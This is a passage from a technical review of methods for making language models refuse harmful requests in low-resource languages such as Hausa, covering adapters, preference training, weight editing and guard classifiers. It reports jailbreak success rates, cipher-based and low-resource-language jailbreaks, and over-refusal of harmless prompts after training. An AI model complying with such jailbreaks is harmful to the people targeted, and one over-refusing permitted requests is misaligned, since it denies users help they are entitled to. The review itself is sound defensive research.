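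Olmo's ASR in Amharic quadrupled after training on Amharic safety data. This is likely because the original Olmo could barely write Amharic, so few of its answers were coherent enough to be harmful. The training data included many helpful Amharic answers, which may have taught the model to write more of the language without teaching it to recognise harmful requests. Following rates before and after training would show whether this happened.

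Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail on Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, ASR was 4.3% for the original model and 1.7% after SFT and DPO. A public version of the same model trained with MPO, the reward-gap method described above, scored 5.1%, slightly worse than the original. Zhao and colleagues had reported large improvements from MPO, but they counted irrelevant answers as failures. Much of that improvement may have come from more relevant answers rather than more refusals.

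### Singlish with a LoRA adapter

A team with one or two GPUs could not repeat the MSafeTemp training. Lim and colleagues worked at a more realistic scale, training a LoRA adapter of rank 128 on 25,000 examples to stop SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct from producing toxic text in Singlish. This model is a version of Llama 3 8B that was adapted to Southeast Asian languages but had not had explicit safety training.

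The Singlish safety data for SEA-Lion was built without translation, by inserting real posts from a Singaporean web forum and from Reddit into conversational prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts, aided by a list of offensive Singlish terms. SEA-Lion generated the rejected answers to these prompts and the answers to the safe ones.

They compared SFT and DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer instead of a pair. It uses the quantity $s(y)$ from the DPO loss, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. With its weighting constants set to 1, the loss for a single answer is

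$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y) - z_0\,]\big) & \text{for a good answer} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z_0 - s(y)\,]\big) & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from where it started. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z_0$ is 2, a good answer with $s(y) = 2$ has a loss of 0.5, and raising $s(y)$ to 12 lowers the loss to 0.27. To get the loss below 0.5, the model has to raise the likelihood of a good answer by more than its overall drift.

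The practical advantage is that KTO can learn from harmless prompts that have one good answer and no bad one. DPO can't use them, so Lim and colleagues ran DPO on the unsafe prompts alone. The results on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe test prompts were as follows:

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
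| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| KTO | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

The last two rows are the most useful for the Hausa team. With the same algorithm, leaving out the harmless prompts raised over-refusal from 1.0% to 30.6%, even though the model understood the language well. Over-refusal after safety training therefore isn't by itself a sign of poor coverage, and the team would first have to rule out a lack of harmless prompts in its training data.

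The choice of prompts also explains why DPO seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. In the Singlish study, all the pairs taught the model to refuse, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 24.0%. Refusals of safe prompts fell in the MSafeTemp study, where most of the pairs taught the model to answer.

Lim and colleagues say in their abstract that their method reduces toxicity in Singlish by 99%, but in their table toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% appears to refer to refusals, since the share of unsafe prompts that the model didn't refuse fell from 90.7% to 0.4%. If the model refused 99.6% of the prompts and 8.7% of its answers were still rated toxic, the toxicity classifier must have labelled many refusals as toxic, perhaps because they repeated words from the prompt. The true reduction in toxicity may therefore be larger than 83%.

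After SFT and KTO, the model scored only about 3% lower on a set of standard English tests of general ability. SFT alone was nearly as good as the combination, so a small team could reasonably start with SFT on a balanced dataset and add preference training only if needed.

A LoRA adapter trained on good native text can make a model safer in a non-standard variety of a language. But Singlish has advantages over Hausa, because it is closer to English and Singaporeans write more online.

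### Filtering translated and distilled data

Lemofouet and colleagues describe two further studies that suggest a small team should spend its time checking examples instead of collecting more.

Paul and colleagues (2025) translated preference data into Hindi with Llama-3.1-405B, which left code, formulas and web addresses intact where ordinary translation programs damage them. They scored the translations for quality, discarded the poor ones, and trained a model with SFT and then DPO. The model did at least as well with 40,000 filtered examples as with 200,000 unfiltered ones. It is unclear from the review whether they used adapters, and the result is described as general alignment, so refusals may be only part of it. Hindi also has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more digital text than Hausa. A translation model and a quality filter that work in Hindi may both fail in Hausa, which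 would leave bad translations in the training data.

The second study is closer to the Hausa team's plan because it used LoRA. Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one cited earlier, collected refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini and trained open multilingual models to imitate them, a method called distillation. This training made the models more resistant to jailbreaks in both high- and low-resource languages, but only when the data was carefully selected. Training on all of o1-mini's refusals raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points.

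The cause was apparently some ambiguous refusals in which the teacher model was borderline between refusing and helping. If an answer begins with an apology and then explains half of what the user wanted, a small model may learn to explain and ignore the apology. Removing these answers reduced the damage. A model can therefore become less safe even when every training example comes from a safer model.

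### What Hausa data can supply

MSafeTemp contains no Hausa training data, but its code is public, and Neuwinger and colleagues have already made a Hausa cultural card for their tests. The team could run the pipeline on the same English prompts to make a Hausa training set. Before the team uses it, Hausa speakers should read a few hundred of the harmless prompts, because their labels were the least reliable even in European languages.

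Good data of this kind can show the model how people phrase dangerous requests in Hausa, which local products or groups those requests involve, and what a proper refusal sounds like. Harmless versions of these requests can show it which similar ones it should answer. It would be very difficult to learn any of this from English alone.

But safety data can't replace ordinary Hausa text. MSafeTemp's training mix has about 9,000 safety examples per language. Even at 500 tokens each, they total about 4.5 million tokens, or about 0.4% of Owodunni and Kumar's 1.2 billion. The safety examples are also repetitive, because they all come from a few thousand English prompts.

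The paired prompts are at least useful for the comparison between Hausa and English recommended above. If the trained model refuses the harmful version of a template and answers the harmless one in English, but refuses or answers both in Hausa, and Hausa speakers confirm that the prompts are sound, training on another ten thousand refusals is unlikely to help.

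## Editing and transplanting small parts of the weights

If a base model handles Hausa poorly, a team will usually train it on ordinary Hausa text before working on safety, perhaps with adapters as described above. This training may make the model refuse harmful requests less often, even if the Hausa text is harmless. Several recent methods try to prevent or undo this loss by changing only part of the weights, and one of them needs no gradient training.

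### Safety lost to harmless data

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of ordinary English instructions and answers. They sent the models harmful English requests and used a guard model to label the answers. The table gives the share of answers labelled unsafe, with adapters of rank 16. The last column gives the results for their remedy, a modified form of LoRA.

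| Model | Before | After LoRA | After SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data in another language also makes models less safe. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, using 70,000 to 80,000 instruction examples per language. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3Guard then judged the models' answers to MultiJail. By Gemma's ratings, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 46.0% to 53.9% for Llama and from 41.4% to 51.9% for Qwen. Qwen3Guard's figures were lower but also rose for both models.

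Korean accounts for much of this. Qwen's unsafe answers in Korean rose from 10.7% to 44.6%, while those in Swahili barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.4%. Qwen had initially refused far more often in Korean, so its unsafe answers had more room to increase. The learning rate can't explain the differences between Qwen's results in Korean, Bengali and Telugu, because Shin and Hwang used the same rate for all three.

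The adaptation was mild and hardly improved the models' command of the four languages. Llama's average score on a reading test in those languages went from 55.1% to 56.3%, and Qwen's stayed at about 70%. Teaching a model Hausa properly would change its weights much more, and might do more damage to its refusals.

### Keeping the adapter out of the way

To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues (not the group behind the detoxification study) trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless material. Its accuracy fell by more than 10 points at every layer when they applied it to the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model represents harmful requests, so the mechanism that used to trigger a refusal no longer detects them.

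The classifier may have failed because the model no longer represents which requests are harmful, or because that information has moved away from the fixed direction the classifier uses. A second classifier, trained on the fine-tuned model's own vectors, could distinguish the two cases. If it worked well, the model would still represent the harm, and a small repair might be enough to restore the refusals.

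SaLoRA keeps the adapter from writing in the directions that matter most for harmful requests. Before training, it passes about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and collects each layer's outputs. It takes the 32 strongest directions of those outputs as the columns of a matrix $U$, and computes

$$C = I - UU^\top$$

Multiplying a vector by $C$ removes whatever part of it lies along those directions. With $A_0$ and $B_0$ as the adapter's starting values, the layer then calculates

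$$h = W_0x + C\,(BA - B_0A_0)\,x$$

For example, if the protected direction is $(1, 0)$ and the adapter would have added $(3, 4)$ to the output, it now adds only $(0, 4)$.

SaLoRA's projection adds little overhead. Preparing SaLoRA took 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours of training, and the saved adapter is twice the usual size. The projection also didn't hurt learning. After training on commonsense questions at rank 16, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 62.9% correctly with SaLoRA and 59.2% with ordinary LoRA. The rate of unsafe answers was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA.

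SaLoRA is a sensible precaution for the Hausa team, but it has some gaps. The 300 prompts come from AdvBench, an English dataset that also supplied the test prompts, so there is no evidence that the projection protects refusals in other languages. SaLoRA also leaves the embeddings unprotected, and Owodunni and Kumar trained those along with the adapters when they added a language. The method is designed to preserve a model's existing refusals, but it left Mistral-7B safer than before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's safety features grew stronger as other features weakened. But if the Hausa team's model never refused in Hausa, there may be nothing to preserve or strengthen.

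### Swapping layers between two models

Layer swapping repairs the damage afterwards by merging two fine-tuned copies of the same chat model, one trained on the target language and the other on English safety data. The merged model takes some layers from each copy. This makes sense if the first and last layers deal mainly with the particular language and the middle ones with meaning, as the experiments on internal vectors suggest. In an earlier version of the method, researchers chose the layers by hand. For Llama, they took the lowest 8 and highest 4 of its 32 layers from the language copy and the rest from the safety copy.

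Shin and Hwang choose the layers automatically, by how much training changed them. For layer $l$ of each copy, they divide the size of the change by the size of the original weights, and then work out the layer's share of the total over all layers:

$$n_l = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_l \rVert}{\lVert W_l \rVert} \qquad\qquad p_l = \frac{n_l}{\sum_j n_j}$$

The merged model takes a layer from the safety copy if the layer's share of the change there exceeds its share in the language copy by more than 0.001. If the language share is larger by more than 0.001, it takes the layer from the language copy. Otherwise it averages the two. For example, a layer with 4.0% of the change in the safety copy and 2.5% in the language copy would come from the safety copy, because the difference is 0.015. A layer with 3.10% and 3.05% would be averaged. A finer version makes this choice separately for the attention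 and feed-forward parts of each layer.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail in the three lower-resource languages. The first figure in each cell is based on Gemma's labels and the second on Qwen3Guard's.

| Model and language | Original | Language copy | English safety copy | Merged by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Bengali | 42.8 / 36.6 | 50.0 / 36.9 | 20.0 / 16.6 | 31.2 / 24.8 |
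| Llama, Telugu | 47.4 / 42.8 | 49.3 / 41.8 | 31.5 / 24.9 | 32.6 / 24.5 |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9 / 14.7 | 58.5 / 17.8 | 33.4 / 10.3 | 48.8 / 13.6 |
| Qwen, Bengali | 32.0 / 17.0 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 31.5 / 14.4 | 26.3 / 15.7 |
| Qwen, Telugu | 50.0 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 51.2 / 34.3 | 45.5 / 33.7 |
| Qwen, Swahili | 72.9 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 75.8 / 31.4 | 74.3 / 29.9 |

Swapping made Llama clearly safer in Bengali and Telugu. But the English safety copy was even safer in nearly every Llama comparison, and it needed only 2,000 English examples and no merging. Its scores on reading, mathematics and general knowledge were at most two points below the merged model's. So in this experiment, a team using Llama would have done about as well without the language training. Merging would be more useful if the language copy had learned something useful to preserve.

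General ability declined slightly. Llama's average over the target languages fell from 51.5% to 50.2% in mathematics and from 37.3% to 36.0% in general knowledge.

The size of a change is also a questionable guide to its importance. Djuhera and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which layers of a LoRA adapter to merge with those of a safety adapter: by the distance between weights, or by direction, meaning how well a layer's update agrees with the difference between the chat model and its base version. They tested both on a Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics, which had raised its unsafe answers to 28.3%. Selecting by distance lowered unsafe answers to 17.4% but cut mathematics accuracy from 78.2% to 42.1%, while selecting by direction lowered them to 8.8% and left accuracy at 78.5%. Their method, SafeMERGE, works on ordinary LoRA adapters and can run without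 a GPU once the adapters are trained, so it would suit a small team better than swapping whole layers. Nobody seems to have tried it on an adapter that teaches a model a low-resource language.

### Calculating a correction without training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) replaces training with a single calculation. The method first looks for safety neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced unsafe answers in several other languages too, but the effect varied. In low-resource languages, the safety neurons overlapped less with those of English, and amplifying a neuron can't help much if a request in Bengali, for example, barely activates it.

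So they change the weights that feed those neurons. Let $X_h$ contain the inputs to a layer for harmful prompts in the target language, one prompt per row, and $X_b$ the inputs for harmless prompts. $W$ holds the weights leading to the safety neurons, and $Y$ the activations that these neurons should have, taken from English. The shortfall is

$$D = Y - X_hW$$

They look for a correction $\Delta$ to $W$ that makes up the shortfall on harmful prompts and does as little as possible on harmless ones:

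$$\min_{\text{rank}(\Delta)\,\le\, r}\ \lVert X_h\Delta - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_b\Delta\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly to protect harmless prompts and how small to keep the correction. The problem ignores the activation function, which makes it simple enough to solve exactly. First compute

$$Q = X_h^\top X_h + \gamma X_b^\top X_b + \lambda I$$

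and find a matrix $R$ such that $Q = R^\top R$. The best correction is then

$$\Delta^* = R^{-1}\big[\,R\,Q^{-1}X_h^\top D\,\big]_r$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_r$ keeps only the $r$ largest singular values of the matrix and sets the others to zero. Without that step, this would be ordinary ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model while keeping its coefficients small.

Suppose there is only one safety neuron, a harmful Hausa prompt has the input vector $(1, 1)$, and a harmless one has $(1, 0)$. The neuron's activation on the harmful prompt is 3 below the English level. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is roughly $\Delta = (0.23, 2.52)$. This raises the activation on the harmful prompt by 2.75, which closes most of the gap, and on the harmless prompt by only 0.23.

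Suppose the model hardly understands Hausa and gives both prompts the vector $(1, 1)$. By the same calculation, the edit raises the activation by 1.46 on both. This closes about half of the gap for the harmful prompt but pushes the harmless prompt equally far towards refusal. No choice of constants can separate two prompts with the same vector.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on translations of StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful English prompts. Bengali had the most unsafe answers in six of their seven models, but in the smallest Qwen, English had slightly more. The next table gives Bengali results for four of the models, with the method used alone and combined with MPO, the reward-gap method described above.

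| Model | Original | Weight edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.2% | 46.0% | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.1% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.2% | 35.8% | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% |

The edit removes less than half of the unsafe answers, which is still a fair amount for a calculation without gradients, and it combines well with training. In Hebrew, though, unsafe answers rose slightly in both Llama models, from 34.8% to 36.7% in the smaller and from 12.5% to 14.7% in the larger. Most models lost less than one point in multilingual mathematics and knowledge after the edit. The largest loss among the models in the table was 2.3 points, in Qwen2.5-3B's knowledge score.

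The rank of the correction hardly mattered. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average share of unsafe answers stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% for every rank from 4 to 512. This agrees with the English LoRA experiments, in which a tiny adapter was enough to make a model refuse, and extends the result to an average over eight languages. But Liang and colleagues don't report how often the edited models refuse harmless requests, and scores in mathematics and knowledge can't rule out over-refusal.

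### Subtracting harm from attention heads

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, edit attention heads, the small units that decide which earlier tokens each token draws on. To find the heads a language relies on, they use five easy tasks translated into that language, such as naming the capital of a country. The procedure for each head is as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct worked examples and record the head's average output.
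2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model does worse on the final question.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, but replace this one head's output with the recorded average.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

The heads with the largest recovery count as the functional heads of that language. Banerjee and colleagues then fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers. The harm vector is the difference between the weights of this copy and those of the original. They keep only its entries for the output weights of the selected heads, and subtract a multiple of these from the original model.

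They describe the result as a change to about 3% of the parameters, but it involves half of all the heads. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 1,024 heads, each with a block of 128 × 4,096 output weights, so 512 heads have about 268 million output weights. That is about 13 times the number of parameters in a rank-8 LoRA adapter applied to every linear layer.

The most detailed results are for a version that uses the same heads for all languages. These are unsafe answers on MultiJail in its three low-resource languages, before and after the edit:

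| Model | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% → 32% | 52% → 22% | 30% → 16% |
| Qwen2-7B | 14% → 11% | 47% → 34% | 30% → 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% → 2% | 10% → 4% | 5% → 2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16% → 15% | 26% → 22% | 23% → 21% |

Averaged over the four models, the edit removed about a third of the unsafe answers in these languages and more than half in the five high-resource ones, as Lemofouet and colleagues would predict. The figures need some caution because the preprint's text reports that low-resource languages often started above 60% and rarely ended below 40%, while no starting figure in this table exceeds 52% for the same original models. On the researchers' own second test, unsafe answers from Phi-3.5-mini in Telugu rose from 12% to 18%.

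General ability barely changed, with MMLU scores within 0.1 points of the original. But MMLU is in English, and changing heads that a model uses for Telugu would be more likely to damage its Telugu than its English. The method also requires the team to produce a deliberately harmful model as an intermediate step and keep it from leaking. Liang and colleagues raise the same objection to a similar method.

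### Training only the shared safety neurons

*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does use gradient training, but only on neurons that matter for refusal in English. (This Zhang group is unconnected with the two cited earlier.) A neuron here is one row or column of an attention matrix, whereas Liang and colleagues looked for safety neurons in the feed-forward layers. A neuron's importance is how much the model's output changes when the neuron is switched off. A language's safety neurons are those in the top 3% by importance for jailbreak prompts but not for ordinary ones. Its shared safety neurons are those it has in common with English.

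Switching these neurons off in Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate outside English from 18.1% to 27.6% on one test, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%. The model still resisted more than 70% of the attacks without these neurons, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they infer that other languages rely strictly on the English mechanism.

For training, they translated 802 English jailbreaks and refusals into the other languages. They computed the gradient as usual but applied it only to the English safety neurons:

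$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the weights of those neurons and 0 for all others, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Training changes only these weights, in the hope that Bengali prompts will activate more of the English neurons.

This worked better than the three edits above, as far as they can be compared. On MultiJail, the attack success rate in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.1% to 4.1% for Gemma-2-9B. When Zhang and colleagues held Bengali out of Llama's training data, the rate still fell from around 70% to between 13% and 15% on two tests. (Two of their tables match the starting figures to the tests differently.) In Nepali, also held out, it fell from 55.9% to 14.0% on MultiJail prompts. But Bengali and Nepali are related, and each was in the training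 data when the other was held out. Training on English alone was unreliable, and in Gemma it more than doubled the average attack success rate. *One Anchor for All* (2026) extends the approach to models that also accept images, with the goal of using only English safety data, but these results make it doubtful that this will work.

The comparison with LoRA looks devastating at first. These are average attack success rates on MultiJail after training with each method:

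| Model | Original | LoRA | All weights | English safety neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 33.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.6% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 33.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 13.1% |

LoRA helped in none of the models. However, Zhang and colleagues report identical LoRA figures for Gemma and Llama on both this test and a second one, so at least one of the two sets is almost certainly a copying error. Only the Qwen comparison avoids this problem, and there LoRA barely changed the attack success rate, while full fine-tuning halved it.

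Even if this result is correct, it doesn't show that the adapter was too small. LoRA trained about 1.05% of Qwen's weights, while training the safety neurons, which make up only 0.53%, worked at least as well as full fine-tuning. Which weights a method changes evidently mattered more than how many. LoRA's learning rate could also have been too low.

Training the safety neurons left general ability largely intact. Gemma's knowledge score went from 79.0% to 79.4% and Qwen's from 85.0% to 84.1%, whereas full fine-tuning cut Gemma's to 12.9%. These scores are averages over English, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Japanese, so they don't measure the effect on Bengali or Nepali. The training data appears to contain only jailbreaks paired with refusals. Leaving out harmless prompts caused a lot of over-refusal in the Singlish experiments, and Zhang and colleagues give only examples, not rates, as evidence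 that their method avoids it.

### What each method asks of a small team

| Method | Weights changed | Data in the target language | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with SFT | About 0.3% at rank 8 | Harmful requests with refusals, harmless ones with answers | Yes |
| Layer swapping | Whole layers | Ordinary instructions with answers | For both copies, but not for the merge |
| Sparse weight editing | Inputs to the safety neurons | Harmful and harmless requests, no answers | No |
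| Soteria | About 3% | Simple tasks with answers | For the harmful copy |
| Shared safety neurons | 0.5% to 0.6% | Harmful requests with refusals | Yes |

LoRA changes fewer weights than Soteria or layer swapping, and it can train the model directly on examples of which Hausa requests to answer. Training only a small set of neurons doesn't necessarily save memory, because the simplest implementation computes gradients for whole matrices and then discards most of them.

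Sparse weight editing has the clearest advantage because the team needs only translated requests and can run the calculation in one pass. The team could reasonably try it first and train an adapter if too many unsafe answers remain.

### A language the model can't read

The methods that transfer safety from English all assume that the model already represents harmful and harmless requests differently in the target language. The second part of the worked example shows what happens when it does not. Earlier studies disagree about how much of this difference remains in low-resource languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu, Ifebi and colleagues found late layers where paired requests were nearly impossible to tell apart.

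None of the experiments in this section includes Yoruba, Zulu, Hausa or any language with even less text. The hardest cases are Swahili, Telugu, Tamil, Bengali and Nepali, and nobody checked whether the models could tell closely matched requests apart in these languages.

Shin and Hwang's method came closest to failing on Swahili in Qwen3-8B. Neither judge found the merged model or the English safety copy safer than the original, although the safety training had cut unsafe answers in English from 21.9% to 1.9%. Yet Qwen understands some Swahili, since it answered 52.3% of the Swahili reading questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for Llama and 25% for guessing. Its main difficulty may be writing the language, because Qin and colleagues found that most of its Swahili answers were incoherent even after their training. Incoherent answers could also explain why Gemma called 73% of the original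 model's answers unsafe and Qwen3Guard only 27%, if the two judges treat them differently. Human labels don't resolve the disagreement, because they agreed with Gemma on 64% of a sample of 50 Swahili answers and with Qwen3Guard on 70%.

Telugu is more informative. Qwen scores much higher than Llama on Telugu comprehension, with 67.7% correct compared with 47.2%. But swapping lowered Llama's rate of unsafe answers in Telugu by 15 to 18 points, depending on the judge, and Qwen's by 5 points or not at all. If poor comprehension were the main obstacle, Qwen should have improved more. Qwen seems to understand many of the requests but fail to connect them to refusal.

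The Hausa team could use sparse weight editing to test the assumption. It would take pairs of Hausa requests that differ only in the harmful phrase, compute the correction from half of the pairs, and measure the safety neurons' activations on the other half. If the activations rise on the harmful requests and stay low on the harmless ones, the model represents the two differently, and an adapter could use that difference. If they rise equally on both at every layer, the team should spend its effort on Hausa text.

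## Safety classifiers trained with adapters

A team can also leave the chat model's weights unchanged and add a separate guard model. The application blocks any request or answer that the guard labels unsafe. This should depend less on pre-training coverage, because the guard has to recognise harm in Hausa but doesn't have to write Hausa. A guard built on Qwen3-8B, which can barely write Swahili, would only have to output a one-word label, and that label can be in English.

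### A verdict takes one word

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat, a chat model for Southeast Asian languages. They used two consumer GPUs and about 1,480 English prompts with their translations into nine languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The original model, when told to answer "safe" or "unsafe", flagged only 15% of the unsafe test prompts. With the adapter, it flagged 97%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters improved almost as much, from 18% to 96.5%.

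The original model flagged few prompts, but about 90% of those were unsafe, compared with the 36% expected from flagging at random. It could evidently detect some of the harm but rarely flagged it, which is the kind of problem a small adapter can fix.

Guard models usually get an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

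$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

SEALGuard's F1 was 98, but the test was probably too easy. All the safe prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the unsafe ones came from other collections, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by style. SEALGuard caught more than 95% of every type of jailbreak, including requests hidden in a cipher or written in Zulu, which isn't one of its ten languages. A model of this size is unlikely to have decoded the cipher. It may have learned to treat any cipher or Zulu text as an attack, since none of the safe prompts contained either. If so, it would block a Zulu speaker's harmless question, much like the "refuse whatever is in Hausa" shortcut described earlier.

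The comparison with Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, is also weaker evidence about language than it seems. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 59% of the ordinary unsafe prompts in English and 50% in the other nine languages. Most of SEALGuard's lead therefore exists in English too, and probably comes from training on the same dataset's definition of unsafe.

### The same base model with and without multilingual data

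*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether pre-training coverage is the obstacle. The team at NVIDIA, which had already built an English guard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a new guard on the same base model with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They used 386,661 examples in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese.

Joshi and colleagues made the data by using a language model to rewrite culturally specific English examples for each target culture, then translating them with Google Translate. To catch translations that had lost the harmful meaning, they translated each example back into English and discarded it if an English guard model gave it a different label. The table shows F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated.

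| Guard | English | Chinese | Hindi | Thai | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 97.3 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| Trained on nine languages | 96.2 | 94.4 | 90.3 | 84.0 | 88.9 |

Both guards had the same pre-training, so poor coverage can't explain why the one with English-only safety training did so badly in Arabic. The base model had learned enough Arabic to recognise toxic text, but that safety training wasn't enough to make the guard do so. Thai remained the weakest of the nine languages on this test.

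Much of this ability was available without any training. When Joshi and colleagues gave the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the guard's instructions, it averaged 77.6 on their own test prompts, compared with 85.2 for the finished guard. A team could start with such a prompt and train an adapter only if the results weren't good enough. Adapting the examples to local cultures raised the average over eight tests only slightly, from 81.7 to 82.8.

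### Languages outside the training data

The nine languages all have a lot of digital text. To see how well the training transfers, Joshi and colleagues also trained guards on two to twelve languages and tested each on 17. The average F1 on their own prompts was 79.1 after training on English and Hindi, 84.3 after adding Arabic and Japanese, and 85.3 with twelve languages. A few varied languages seem to give most of the benefit. However, the averages include the training languages, and the others, such as Italian, Korean and Finnish, are also well resourced. *CREST* (2025) uses clusters of languages to choose which ones to train on and to guide transfer to many others.

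Transfer was weaker in *IndicGuard*, which included less widely written languages. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Gemma-3-4B, stored at 4 bits, with two GPUs of about 15 GB each. They used about 25,000 examples in each of eleven languages: English and ten languages of South Asia. They then tested the guard in six held-out languages. These are its F1 scores for classifying requests, on a scale of 0 to 100:

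| Language | In the training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 89.1 |
| Tamil (weakest trained language) | Yes | 87.2 |
| Nepali | No | 83.9 |
| Assamese | No | 82.9 |
| Maithili | No | 80.6 |
| Sanskrit | No | 79.1 |
| Dogri | No | 76.9 |
| Konkani | No | 75.3 |

Bramhecha and colleagues call the loss in held-out languages marginal and put it at about 4% to 8%. But the guard scored almost 13 points lower on Konkani than its average for the trained languages, and it misjudged about one in four Konkani requests. Konkani is closely related to Marathi, which was in the training data, so the guard could do worse on a language with no close relative there.

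Poor pre-training coverage is a plausible reason, since Konkani and Dogri have far less digital text than Nepali. But Bramhecha and colleagues didn't measure coverage, and the Konkani and Dogri test prompts may also be poorer translations.

Training on a language directly seems to help. Bramhecha and colleagues also tested CultureGuard, which had not been trained on Malayalam. It scored 78.9 in Malayalam, compared with 87.4 for their own guard, which had. Their guard was also about 3 points better in English, so perhaps 5 points of the 8-point gap in Malayalam come from the Malayalam data.

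They report that the guard flagged 0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, an English test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, but this result is unreliable. Their percentages fit a count in which only one of 450 prompts was labelled safe, while the standard test has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. By the same figures, the guard flagged 263 prompts in total. If they used the standard test, at least 63 of those were safe, so the false-alarm rate was at least 25%.

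### Guards that explain their verdicts

Some newer guards write a short explanation before the verdict. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, trained one with QLoRA at rank 32 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first used SFT on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. Then they applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each request, the guard writes several explanations with verdicts, and each gets a reward $r_i$, mainly for a correct verdict in the right format. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

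$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If three of four verdicts are correct and earn a reward of 2, and the wrong one earns 0, then $A_i$ is 0.58 for each correct verdict and −1.73 for the wrong one. This works only if the guard understands the request at least some of the time. A guard that doesn't understand Hausa would guess correctly about half the time, and training would reinforce whatever explanation came before the lucky guess.

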